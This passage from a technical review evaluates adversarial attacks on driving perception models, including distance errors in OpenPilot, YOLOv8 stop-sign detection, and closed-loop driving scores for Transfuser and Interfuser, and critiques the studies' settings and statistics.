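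The step size may be another problem. The attack uses Adam, an update rule that rescales each variable's step, with a learning rate of 0.03. Adam's first step moves each value by about the learning rate, which is almost the whole perturbation budget of 0.031. The first perturbation is therefore close to a full-strength random pattern, and later steps have little room to improve it gradually. As with NES on classifiers, the attack may have failed more because of its settings than because of the model.

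The study is a pilot with no white-box comparison. Its planned tests with random noise, blurring and repeated clean queries were unfinished, so the results on the demonstration page may be due more to the model's general instability than to the search.

### Distance and stop signs

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on two driving tasks. The first task was estimating the distance to the car ahead with the model used in OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The attacks changed only the region of each video frame that contained that car. The table gives the average error in metres for each distance range. CAP-Attack is a white-box method that carries its patch from one frame to the next.

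| Distance to the car | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack | FGSM | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 34.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 | 0.30 |
| 20–40 m | 8.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 m | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| 60–80 m | 8.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 0.14 |

An average error of 34 metres would make a car 15 metres away appear 49 metres away. Auto-PGD caused about twice the error of FGSM at every range. A success rate might not show this difference if both attacks passed its threshold. All three gradient attacks had by far the largest effect within 20 metres. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a nearby car fills more of the image, so the attack can change a larger area.

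These averages may understate the errors. Other results in the paper include negative averages, so errors in opposite directions apparently cancel. Gaussian noise may therefore have changed individual estimates even though its average errors are near zero.

The second task was detecting stop signs with YOLOv8, and the ranking of the attacks reversed. Mean average precision was 70.5% with Gaussian noise, 72.7% under FGSM and 95.1% under Auto-PGD. Random noise can't be stronger than the best white-box attack of the same size, because a white-box attacker could use the same noise. The perturbations may have had different sizes, or Auto-PGD may have optimised an unsuitable loss. Chen and colleagues don't state the perturbation sizes, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

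SimBA was the only query-based black-box attack they tested, and only on stop signs. It reduced detection less than noise or FGSM did. This is weak evidence that an evolution strategy would also do poorly. SimBA resembles a (1+1)-ES in keeping one candidate and accepting changes that help, but it takes fixed-size steps along a fixed set of directions and doesn't learn a search distribution. Ilie and colleagues found that their evolution strategy, EvoBA, needed fewer queries than SimBA on classifiers. The study also has no black-box result for distance estimation, the task where the gradient attacks did the most damage.

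### When does a wrong frame become a failed drive?

All the errors so far were measured on individual images. A driving system also uses other frames and sensors, and its actions change what the camera sees next. Li and colleagues warn that perception errors can spread to planning and action. Their survey includes an attack on object tracking that perturbs only a few frames but causes a lasting failure. But a system can also recover from a brief error, so the error in one frame isn't enough to predict a crash.

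*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two complete driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator where each decision affected the next frame. The attacks targeted only the cameras, and none queried the driving systems or used an evolution strategy. One attack, SNAL, adds faint patterns that make object detectors report objects that are not there. The patterns have an ℓ∞ limit of 4 or 8, presumably in grey levels.

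The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

| Frames attacked | Transfuser, ε = 4 | Transfuser, ε = 8 | Interfuser, ε = 4 | Interfuser, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
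| Every 11th | 60 | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Every 4th | 1.1 | 21.6 | 70 | 35 |
| Every frame | 23.4 | 5.4 | 70 | 50 |

Attack success does not increase smoothly with perturbation size here, as it does on classifiers. With ε = 4, attacking every fourth frame was far worse for Transfuser than attacking every frame. When SNAL attacked every fourth frame, doubling ε raised Transfuser's score.

A few chance events could explain much of this. A score of 60 on a completed route corresponds to one collision with another vehicle, and a score of 42 corresponds to one such collision and running one red light. The results come from a single route, where small differences in timing could determine whether the car hits another vehicle. Measuring the effect of ε would require repeated runs on many routes.

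An attack's severity is also hard to judge from the final score, because a car can score close to zero either by driving dangerously or by hardly moving. Blurring every frame gave Transfuser a score of 0.13, with many infractions over 65% of the route. Severe electromagnetic interference gave it 0.26, with no infractions, but the car covered only 0.26% of the route.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the system's actions. With no attack, the same caution made it time out after 74.2% of the route. Under some attacks it finished the route, and it scored 100 in three of the electromagnetic interference tests. A perturbation can therefore corrupt the camera images and still improve the score.

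In a closed loop, an evolution strategy would also struggle to keep up with the changing scene. The patch attack on YOLOv5 took a median of 1,079 queries, which would be 54 seconds of driving at one query per frame and the simulator's 20 frames a second. The attacker would have to query a separate copy of the model much faster than real time, or prepare a perturbation in advance that works across many frames. A white-box attacker could update a patch with one or a few gradients per frame, as CAP-Attack does, so gradient access may be a larger advantage on video than on single images.
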